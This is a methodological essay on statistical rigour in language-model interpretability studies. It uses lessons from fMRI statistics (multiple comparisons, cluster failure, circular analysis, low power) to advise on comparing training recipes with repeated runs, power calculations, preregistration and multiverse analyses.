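In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that, using standard methods of the time, they found voxels that significantly predicted the emotional situations. They had deliberately not corrected for multiple tests. Early fMRI studies commonly used an uncorrected threshold of 0.001 for each voxel, and *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* calculates that 100,000 tests at that threshold could produce up to 100 false positives. Even a threshold that looks strict can let through many false positives when there are enough tests, which is a bigger problem when testing the tens of thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder than when testing 32 layers.

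Even researchers who corrected for multiple tests could get too many false positives. Many used cluster-size inference, which is related to the cluster-based test for layers. It groups adjacent voxels that exceed a cutoff and tests whether the group is larger than expected by chance. Common software estimated the sizes expected by chance from assumptions about how similar neighbouring voxels are. In *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) tested this method by analysing scans of resting people as if they had been performing a task, so that any group effect was false. They ran two million group analyses. With a cutoff of p = 0.01, up to 60% of analyses found at least one significant cluster, instead of the intended 5%. Tests of individual voxels kept their error rate below 5%.

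The main cause was that the correlation between voxels fades with distance more slowly than the software assumed. The time-series formula for tokens has a similar weakness in deep layers.

*Cluster failure* (2016), as published, seemed to cast doubt on all 40,000 fMRI studies, and Neuroskeptic's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) collected headlines about 15 years of invalid research. The researchers corrected the sentences responsible. *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), a post by one of them on the NISOx blog, estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the worst setting and that a further 13,000 had apparently used no statistical correction, which the headlines mostly omitted. The post adds that a strong effect may survive a better analysis, so a flawed method does not make a paper's conclusion false.

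Other researchers disputed the scope of the problem. Flandin and Friston replied in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that the method fails only with a low cutoff, and that this was already well known. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) showed in *Cluster failure* that the results depend heavily on the resolution to which researchers resample the images. Because others thought the pretend tasks unrealistic, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) tried new ones in *Cluster failure revisited*, with two kinds of event and timings that varied between people. They found essentially the same error rates. They also lowered their estimate of the number of affected studies to about 2,500 out of 23,000.

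Permutation tests did better, but they also failed in one setting, the analysis of a single group of people. There, the test randomly reverses the sign of each person's result, just as the max-statistic test for two checkpoints reverses the sign of each prompt's differences. This gave too many false positives, particularly in one of three datasets. Eklund and colleagues traced part of the problem to a large vein at the top of the head, whose signal happened to match the pretend task at the same location in many people. Reversing signs cannot remove an artefact that points the same way in everyone. Cleaning the data with a classifier trained on that dataset and using a two-sided test brought the false positive rate back to about 5%. In language models, a difference in activation scale or tokenisation could cause the same problem by pushing every prompt's scores in the same direction.

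The method of the cluster study transfers well. A team with ten runs of one recipe can repeatedly split them into two groups of five, treat the groups as if they came from different recipes, and count how often its test finds a difference. A test that treats prompts or tokens as the sample will probably find a difference in far more than 5% of the splits.

### Measuring where the effect looked largest

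In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues examined all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found circular analysis in 57 (42%) and could not tell in another 20.

Their main demonstration used an analysis that appeared to separate training data from test data. People looked at pictures of objects while performing one of two tasks. The researchers picked the voxels that responded differently between conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered scanning sessions and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the kind of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy. Random numbers gave equally good results, because the researchers had picked the voxels using all the sessions, including those used for testing. When they picked voxels using independent data, accuracy fell to chance for the task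 and to about 75% for the kind of object, which was still significant. Selection bias had produced the task result and inflated the object result. An interpretability team would make the same mistake if it chose attention heads using all its prompts before splitting them to train and test a probe.

In 2009, Vul and colleagues raised a related objection to social neuroscience studies that reported very high correlations between brain activity and personality or behaviour. These studies often selected voxels because their activity correlated with the trait or behaviour, then reported the correlation in those same voxels. With 16 people, a voxel reaches p < 0.001 only if its correlation is at least 0.74, so the selected voxels will show a high correlation even if the true correlation is small or zero.

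Critics argued over which practices selection affected and by how much, but few denied that it inflates results. In *The Failure of Blobology*, Hanson (2022) considers this an old statistical problem with an old solution, cross-validation. Kriegeskorte and colleagues were themselves cautious about the 57 papers, because a paper's main claim may not depend on its circular analysis and the distortion may be small.

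### Seventy teams, one dataset

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave the same fMRI data to 70 teams and asked each whether the data supported nine hypotheses about brain activity during a decision task. Hanson reports that 84% of teams answered yes for one hypothesis, 6% for each of three others, and between 22% and 37% for the remaining five. Hanson objects that agreement is much higher, at 80%, if "no" also counts as a result.

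That figure is the average share of teams that gave the majority answer. Two randomly chosen teams would have agreed about 71% of the time. But since most answers were "no", they would have agreed about 60% of the time even if the rate of "yes" answers had been the same for every hypothesis. The teams' conclusions depended on the data, but much less than a reader of any single team's report would have assumed.

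Interpretability researchers have at least as many choices to make, including which probe, layer and prompts to use and how to average over tokens. Standard errors don't reflect the variation these choices cause, just as they don't reflect the difference between Alam's two readings of one unclear formula. A team can show some of this variation by reporting its result under every reasonable analysis, though it will usually think of fewer alternatives than 70 teams would.

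Even when researchers agree on where brain activity occurs, they may not know what it means. Reverse inference is the step from activity in a region to a mental process, such as concluding that people felt fear because the amygdala was active. It is unreliable because most regions take part in many processes. Researchers can make the same inference from a probe's output. Suppose a probe for test-like prompts fires on 90% of tests but also on 30% of ordinary prompts, perhaps because they are formally worded. If 5% of all prompts are tests, only 14% of the prompts it fires on will be tests. A team that finds the probe fires more often in model A than in another model needs to rule out that A has merely become more sensitive to formal wording.

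### Small samples

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. Button and colleagues made low power a central concern in 2013. Their analysis put median power in cognitive neuroscience at 0.21, according to *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*. Low power also worsens the winner's curse, the tendency of significant results to overstate effects. At a power of 0.21, significant results in the right direction overstate the effect by a factor of about 2.2 on average.

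Comparisons of recipes can easily have power this low. Suppose the true gap is 0.04 and the standard deviation between runs is 0.03, as before. With three runs per recipe and unlimited prompts, a t-test would detect the gap only about 24% of the time.

Karl Friston, a leading developer of fMRI statistics, defended small samples by arguing that very large ones make trivial effects statistically significant. Tal Yarkoni objected publicly, and then published Friston's reply in *A very classy reply from Karl Friston*. Friston agreed that his argument had considered a single test and ignored the high thresholds needed when testing many voxels. With those thresholds, a small study finds only the effects that chance has exaggerated most. Friston also agreed that researchers should ideally report confidence intervals, which settles much of the worry about trivial effects because an interval shows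 whether an effect is small.

The number of participants a brain imaging study needs depends on the claim. Marek and colleagues (2022) concluded that studies linking brain measures to traits across people need thousands of participants. Critics replied that this does not hold for all brain imaging, because correlations across people are weak while many effects within a person are strong. These sample sizes don't transfer directly to training runs, so a team has to estimate the size of its own effect and how much its own runs vary.

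### What changed, and whether it helped

fMRI researchers have tightened their statistical thresholds, begun to use separate scans to locate a region before measuring it (independent localisers), registered their plans in advance, shared data and recruited more participants. The evidence that these reforms worked is uneven.

Sample sizes in fMRI studies have grown. FMRIB gave ten people as typical, and *Statistical inferences under the Null hypothesis* cites older advice to use at least 12, and more than 20 for reliable results. The median was 33 in the 388 papers that *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* examined. The survey also cites an earlier finding that 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction for multiple tests. Correction is now easier because all three major software packages support group-level permutation tests.

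Shared data let researchers check findings across many studies. *Neuroscout, a unified platform for generalizable and reproducible fMRI research* tested well-known effects in twenty datasets with varied stimuli. The Liverpool EEG researchers behind the catalogue of 6,674 recordings released all their data on one brain response to symmetry, published or not. The response was about 30% weaker in their unpublished work but still clearly present. They do not attribute the difference to publication bias, because the published and unpublished experiments used different stimuli and tasks. They also found that with their usual 24 participants, they had only a 60% chance of detecting one of their weaker effects, and that they would need 38 for an 80% chance.

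Some errors have persisted. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that circular reasoning affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks in a decade. This estimate includes a broader error, presenting existing knowledge as a new discovery. *Inter-subject correlations and their behavioral associations vary across movies* reports that researchers who use films as stimuli still mostly treat them as fixed. When that study modelled its eight films as a sample, a few brain regions showed consistent associations, but most effects were specific to individual films.

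These figures are stronger evidence that practice changed than that findings became more reliable. Larger samples and independent data should help for mathematical reasons. The case for preregistration rests more on judgment, because researchers who preregister may differ from others in many ways.

### Where the analogy fails

An fMRI scanner gives a different reading each time a person sees the same face, whereas a language model's activations are almost identical each time it is given the same input. Much of the early work in fMRI statistics was about separating signal from measurement noise, a problem that hardly exists for models.

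Another difference is that scanner time limits how many faces a person can look at, whereas a team can run thousands of prompts through a model overnight. The stimulus problem is therefore easy to solve for models, provided the prompts are varied. Thousands of prompts from six templates would resemble the six stories more than the 7,000 arithmetic problems.

fMRI researchers mostly observe. Interpretability researchers can change a single activation and rerun the model, which gives them much better evidence about causes inside it. They can also build networks that lack whatever training is supposed to have added, while Eklund and colleagues had to borrow resting scans and found that even those contained artefacts. But an intervention on one model shows how that model works. It does not show that the recipe would produce the same mechanism again, so it does not replace further training runs.

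Comparing individual components across models can be harder than comparing regions across brains. Human brains share an anatomy, so fMRI researchers can align them to a common template. Models fine-tuned from the same base also correspond fairly well, but when models are trained from scratch, a neuron or feature in one run may have no counterpart in another.

The number of runs is the more serious difference. The early fixed-effects studies pooled their data wrongly, but they usually had several participants, so a later researcher who had the data could often correct the error by redoing the analysis with random effects. No reanalysis can do this when there is only one run per recipe, so calling the problem "interpretability's fixed-effects error" would understate it.

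### One participant, studied closely

Some neuroscientists choose to scan a few people for many hours each instead of many people briefly. There are good statistical reasons for this approach, and it is the best defence of studying one model in depth.

Averaging can hide what individuals have in common. A region with the same function may sit in a slightly different place in each brain, so at any fixed location, some people show the effect and others do not. Gao and Ivanova (2026), in *Scaling laws for group-constrained, subject-specific task fMRI analyses*, compared ordinary random-effects analysis with a method that finds the region separately in each person, within limits set by the group. Across 16 contrasts, locating the region individually gave much larger effects. Similarly, the layer of Rivière and Trott's attention head varied between runs, so an average at any one layer would understate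 the effect. A team can instead find the head in each run with one set of prompts and measure it with another, while still treating the number of runs as the sample size.

The other reason is that one case can be enough to show that something is possible. Fries and Maris ask how many talking dogs a journal should require before publishing a report. A single dog would prove that dogs can talk, though not that they usually do. Nadaf's removal of the reckless-persona directions likewise shows that such directions can matter in a language model.

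A difference between two models is not usually strong evidence on its own, because any two training runs differ somewhere.

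## A corrected comparison, from design to report

In the running example, the team's two models differ by 0.04 at the layer where the gap is largest. The team can use this difference to form a hypothesis about recipes A and B, then test it by training new models.

### Writing the plan

The claim determines which parts of the experiment the team has to repeat. Here the claim is that fine-tuning this base model with recipe A instead of recipe B raises the average probe score on prompts of a stated kind. It covers new training runs and new prompts, but not other base models.

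The team then commits to one primary measure. To compute it, the team divides each model's probe scores by their standard deviation, averages them over the tokens of each prompt except the first, then averages over prompts. This gives each run one number per layer. The plan lists other measures, such as the AUROC of a probe refitted to each model, as secondary.

To choose the layer, the team trains five pilot runs of each recipe, tests them on 1,000 prompts, and picks the layer with the largest average gap. The final test uses different runs and prompts, so chance differences that made this layer stand out in the pilot can't inflate the final result. A team that can't run a pilot can choose a depth in advance. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares language models with vision models, uses the middle and last layers, and calculates the maximum over layers under a preregistered plan.

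Where possible, the runs come in pairs. Both runs in a pair start from the same weights and see the data in the same order, as far as the recipes allow. Sharing a seed number may achieve nothing by itself. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026), scores from two training methods for image models correlated across images at 0.878 when the runs shared a seed number and at 0.876 when they did not.

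Finally, the plan lists the seeds. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a comparison of two architectures for agents in small grid worlds, named three pilot seeds before any runs and fixed a rule for drawing 27 more. Such a rule stops researchers from quietly replacing a run they dislike. The plan should also cover runs that go wrong, as two of the ten largest models did for van der Wal and colleagues. The team keeps these runs unless the plan gives a reason to exclude them that does not depend on the probe score.

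### How many runs

With plentiful prompts, the number of runs per recipe that will detect a true gap δ in 80% of studies is roughly

*R* = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs, 1.96 is the *z* required for significance at 0.05, and 0.84 is the extra margin that makes the test succeed 80% of the time. For σ = 0.03 and δ = 0.04, this gives 8.8. The team also has to estimate σ from the same runs, which raises the number to ten.

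| True gap | Runs per recipe, unpaired | Pairs, if paired runs correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.06 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.02 | 37 | 20 |

These numbers are for t-tests. A permutation test on pairs requires at least six pairs, however large the gap.

The original gap of 0.04 is a poor choice for δ because it came from the peak layer of a single pair of models and is probably too high. The smallest gap that would matter is a better choice, though it can require many more runs, since halving δ roughly quadruples the number needed.

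Even 2,000 prompts can be too few for a claim about prompts in general. With ten runs per recipe, they give only about 64% power, because the choice of prompts still contributes over a third of the variance. Using 20,000 prompts raises the power to about 79%. At 50 tokens each, processing them means running a million tokens through each model, which takes little compute compared with training.

The pilot's estimate of σ is uncertain. Knopov and Shvai tested the usual procedure on a public collection of 1,000 training runs of one small image classifier. They drew a pilot of five runs per group, calculated how many runs an equivalence test would need for 80% power, and drew that many new runs. The test succeeded only 60 to 66% of the time, because pilots often underestimate the spread and usually miss the rare bad runs. When they replaced the pilot's variance with the upper end of a one-sided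 80% confidence interval, the success rate rose to between 78 and 80%.

In the running example, suppose the pilot gives a σ of 0.03. The upper bound on σ is about 0.040, so the team needs 17 runs per recipe instead of ten. Five pairs are too few to measure how well pairing works, so the team trains 17 pairs without counting on any gain from pairing.

If recipes A and B differ in both data and objective, the team can also train the two mixed combinations. With five runs of each of the four combinations, it can use all 20 models to compare the two datasets, ten runs against ten, and use them all again to compare the two objectives. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) uses this design with 16 combinations of training ingredients and two seeds each, so all 32 runs contribute to every comparison. It also shows why repeated runs matter. A standard method that infers the noise from one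 seed per combination gave an estimate of 0.0102, almost three times the 0.0036 from the repeated runs.

### Running the test

The team trains its 34 new models, runs each on 20,000 new prompts, and subtracts B's average from A's within each pair. Suppose the 17 differences at the chosen layer average 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The standard error is 0.03/√17, or 0.0073, which gives a 95% interval from 0.010 to 0.040 and a p-value of about 0.003.

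This interval applies to new training runs tested on the study's own prompts. Adding the prompt term widens it slightly, to between 0.008 and 0.042. With 1,000 prompts instead of 20,000, the wider interval would have been about −0.01 to 0.06, although the run-level p-value could still have been 0.003.

A bootstrap that resamples both runs and prompts accounts for variation in both, but it needs enough runs. In simulations where runs varied a lot, Knopov and Shvai found that its 95% intervals contained the true difference 84% of the time with two runs per method, and 94 to 95% of the time with five to eight. Intervals that resampled only the test items contained it about 53% of the time, regardless of the number of runs.

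The test at the chosen layer needs no correction for multiple layers because the pilot fixed that layer. For the other 31 layers, the team runs a max-statistic test that reverses the sign of whole pairs at all layers together. The team then plots the depth curve with the resulting bands so readers can see whether the effect is confined to one region.

The team can report that recipe A raised the average score by 0.025 standard deviations at the chosen layer (95% interval 0.008 to 0.042), based on 17 pairs of runs from one base model. This result supports the claim about the recipes, though the estimated effect is smaller than the 0.04 that prompted the study. To show instead that the recipes differ by less than 0.02, the team would have needed about 40 unpaired runs per recipe, even if the true difference were zero.

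### Cheaper runs and what they assume

Forty-four fine-tuning runs, including the pilot, are feasible for a small model but not for a large one. The team could run the comparison on a smaller model, assuming that the recipes' effect does not depend on size. Van der Wal and colleagues give some support for this assumption. They found that representations of linguistic properties developed along similar paths in models from 14 to 410 million parameters, and they suggest that small models reliably predict this development in larger ones. But accuracy on some tasks fell late in training at every size except the largest. A sensible compromise is to estimate the effect with many runs of a small model and check its direction with two or three runs of a large one.

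Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) also reduces the cost, but the team must assume that training a small adapter changes activations in the same way as training all the weights. If the claim covers other base models, repeating only the last stage of training can leave out most of the variation. *GSLM2* (2026) measured this in a speech system with two stages, an encoder that turns sound into representations and a language model trained on top. Retraining the encoder accounted for between 67% and 98% of the variance in scores, depending on the test.

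Researchers can use public families of models instead of training their own, but they are then limited to the recipes the developers chose. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses three such families, Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, as sources of models that differ only in their seed. The Pythia runs repeat a single recipe, so researchers can use them to measure how much a probe score varies between runs, or how often an analysis finds a difference where there is none, but not to measure the effect of changing the recipe. DataDecide allows that comparison because it includes one set of seeds trained on the dataset C4 and another trained on Dolma.

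### Reporting one run per recipe

A team that cannot train more models can still report useful results. The simplest option is to limit the claim to the two checkpoints, test it on held-out prompts, and note that the team trained only one model with each recipe.

A study with one run per recipe can also borrow an estimate of σ, the standard deviation between runs, from similar models. The gap between two single runs has to be larger than 2.77σ (2.77 is 1.96 × √2) to exceed the usual difference between two runs of the same recipe. If σ is 0.03, that threshold is 0.083, about twice the original gap of 0.04. With that gap measured on 1,000 prompts, the interval for the difference between the recipes would be about −0.05 to 0.13.

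Borrowed estimates of σ can be badly wrong, though. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which uses the same 2.77σ rule for speech models, found that the number of seeds needed to detect a given difference between groups of speakers fell from five to one when the training data grew from 460 to 960 hours. Knopov and Shvai found standard deviations between runs of 0.002, 0.005 and 0.061 across three language tasks with the same kind of model. A team that borrows σ should therefore show how its conclusion changes if the true value is two or three times as large.

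An intervention on one model can support a causal claim about that model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals for such experiments. In one experiment, a corrupted prompt makes GPT-2 Small fail to complete a sentence with the right name, and the experimenter copies in the activations of a few attention heads from a run on the correct prompt. Copying three heads restored about 96% of the original behaviour, and 110 trials were enough to establish that the true average was at least 90%. The intervals remain valid even if the experimenter checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good enough, but they apply only to the network tested.

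Otherwise, the team can present the difference as a hypothesis and publish the activations and a test plan, so that someone with more computing power can run the test.

### Where the published advice disagrees

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a general workflow. Researchers specify the behaviour they want to explain and the kinds of explanation they will consider. They report how much of the behaviour the best explanation fails to capture, whether other explanations fit equally well, and how uncertain the estimate is. They then compare the result with suitable controls, such as randomised networks, and state the scope of the claim. The paper argues that this need not take much computation, since methods applied to a trained model require no retraining.

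That is true of claims about a finished model. For claims about training recipes, retraining takes the most resources, and the paper mentions seeds only as one of several things researchers might vary. Its workflow is more useful for non-identifiability, which repeated runs cannot resolve.

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, ICML 2026) proposes a framework called Predict-Intervene-Validate, which requires much more evidence. Researchers derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it, and test it on models they have not examined. They then change the mechanism directly, with controls, and check that the claim holds in new conditions without adjusting any settings. Bugaud applied this to a mechanism in small recurrent networks. The registered prediction reached an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 fresh models, all 393 alterations of the mechanism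 had the expected effect, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the scale.

The framework treats models as the population, which is necessary for a claim about training recipes. But training 300 new models is realistic only if each one is tiny. A team with 34 fine-tuned models could follow the same steps in the same order with fewer models: register the gap it expects, test for it on new pairs, and intervene on the direction in several of those pairs.

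In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) are less concerned with sample sizes and propose five principles for moving from observed patterns to mechanisms. They stress that drawing conclusions about the outside world from a mechanism in a model requires evidence from beyond the model.

Researchers are also often advised to distrust p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. In a study with 80% power, only about a quarter of significant results fall in this range, and about two fifths are below 0.001. If nearly all of a paper's significant results lie just under 0.05, they therefore probably reflect luck or selection. Researchers are then advised to gather more data until the result is clear, since interpretability data are usually easy to collect.

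This works well for claims about checkpoints, but for claims about recipes the team would have to add training runs rather than prompts. It would need about 22 unpaired runs per recipe, instead of ten, to reach p < 0.001 with 80% power.

Collecting more data after a disappointing result also raises the false positive rate. If the team tests after ten runs per recipe, and again after 20 if the first test isn't significant, it will find a significant difference between equivalent recipes about 8% of the time instead of 5%. The team can keep the rate at 5% by planning both tests in advance and requiring a p-value below about 0.029 at each.

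### Preregistration

Preregistering a study means recording its hypothesis and planned analysis before seeing the data. Preregistration is easier to trust when the models have not been trained yet, because nobody can have looked at their activations.

"Preregistration" can refer to arrangements of very different strength. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) states that its preregistrations are files in the project's own repository, with timestamps and digital fingerprints, rather than entries in an independent registry. Such files help honest researchers remember what they planned, but outsiders can verify less from them than from registry entries.

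*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stronger form of preregistration for studies of released models. Researchers register the test and a rule for choosing a future model, then run the test when a qualifying model appears. This works because results from trying many analyses on one model often fail to transfer to another. The rule has to be precise enough for a stranger to apply, even if a developer abandons a model family. In a comparison of training recipes, however, a newly released model usually differs in many other ways, so a failed test would not show which difference was responsible.

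Researchers who preregister a study can still change their minds. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of how models represent intermediate results in arithmetic, labels every analysis. "Pre-registered" means that the thresholds were fixed before the run, "rule before running" means that the idea came later but the criterion was still set before the result, and "exploratory" and "pilot" mark the rest. The paper reports one gain of 6.4 points as unclear because the registered threshold was 8.25, and another test as unscorable because a sanity check failed. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) added outcomes to its registered plan without editing the plan's rules, and listed its deviations.

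### Many reasonable analyses

A plan commits a team to one analysis, but another competent team might have planned a different one. A multiverse analysis tests the same hypothesis under every combination of choices that researchers could justify.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) did this for circuit discovery in GPT-2 Small. It combined search methods, ways of disabling components, measures of success and other settings into 15,840 analyses, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about how the model works. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, to late layers.

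Part of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and looked only at their location, the statements differed 27% of the time, against 38% for random circuits. The results therefore contain some information about location, but a reader who saw only one analysis would be overconfident. The study covers one small model and one task.

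The running example leaves at least five choices open: averaging over tokens or using the last one, standardising the scores or using AUROC, keeping the ready-made probe or refitting it, using the pilot's layer or the middle one, and weighting prompts equally or by length. Combining these five choices gives 32 analyses of the same 34 models. The team should report how many of them agree with the main result and which choice changes that result most.

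The 32 results share the same data, so they are not 32 independent pieces of evidence, and Mahale therefore calculates no p-value across analyses. The share of results that agree also depends on which analyses researchers include. In Mahale's study, one of the four measures of success supplied 52% of the usable results because the others more often failed to produce a circuit. *IPMAN* (2026) makes a related argument that the usual plots of multiverse results do not help readers focus on the analytic choices, even though most scholars of the method recommend that focus.

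### Exploratory work and large effects

Some researchers object that exploratory work should be exempt from these requirements. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise states that its framework is not intended for studies meant to generate hypotheses. Requiring 17 pairs of runs before anyone examines activations would stop most useful exploration, including the comparison that started the running example.

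But exploratory work still needs accurate wording, even when it is exempt from testing. Researchers should report how many layers, probes and models they looked at, and should not conclude that a recipe "strengthens" a representation. Many promising hypotheses fail when tested. In Bugaud's study, 13 of 15 candidates missed their registered thresholds.

If removing one direction abolishes a behaviour in every trial, a formal test adds little to the claim that the direction matters in that model. But the size of an effect can depend heavily on the intervention. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a small image classifier by swapping some of its internal values between images. The simplified version gave the same answer as the original network 98% of the time when each value had a one in ten chance of being swapped, and 56% of the time when the chance was one in two. Random controls are also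 necessary, since disabling randomly chosen heads once made Xu's model nine times as accurate.

An effect can also be much larger than the variation between runs, but only reruns can show this. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, the two training methods differed by 0.042 to 0.050 on the main accuracy measure, while the original run of each method differed from the average of its two reruns by at most 0.0015. Three runs per method are convincing here, even though the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.10.

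### A short checklist

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, call for shared guidelines but warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. A study can report every item below and still use a poor probe. Reporting them only lets readers judge which claim the data support. Marosi and Antal give a good example of the second item, since they name the training run as their unit of replication and list the conditions they ran only once.

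- **Claim:** whether it concerns these checkpoints or the recipes, and which base models and prompts it covers.
- **Runs:** the number of independent training runs per recipe, what a new seed changed, and which conditions had a single run.
- **Prompts:** the number of prompts and of separate templates or sources.
- **Selection:** how the researchers chose the layer and probe, on which runs and prompts, and how many alternatives they tried.
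- **Effect:** the raw gap and its interval, with a statement of whether the interval covers new prompts, new runs or both.
- **Run variation:** the standard deviation between runs, and its source if borrowed.
- **Controls:** what the researchers compared the gap with, and how many times they repeated each random control.
- **Status:** which analyses they planned, which they added later, and the outcome of every planned one.
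- **Alternatives:** other explanations that fit the data equally well.
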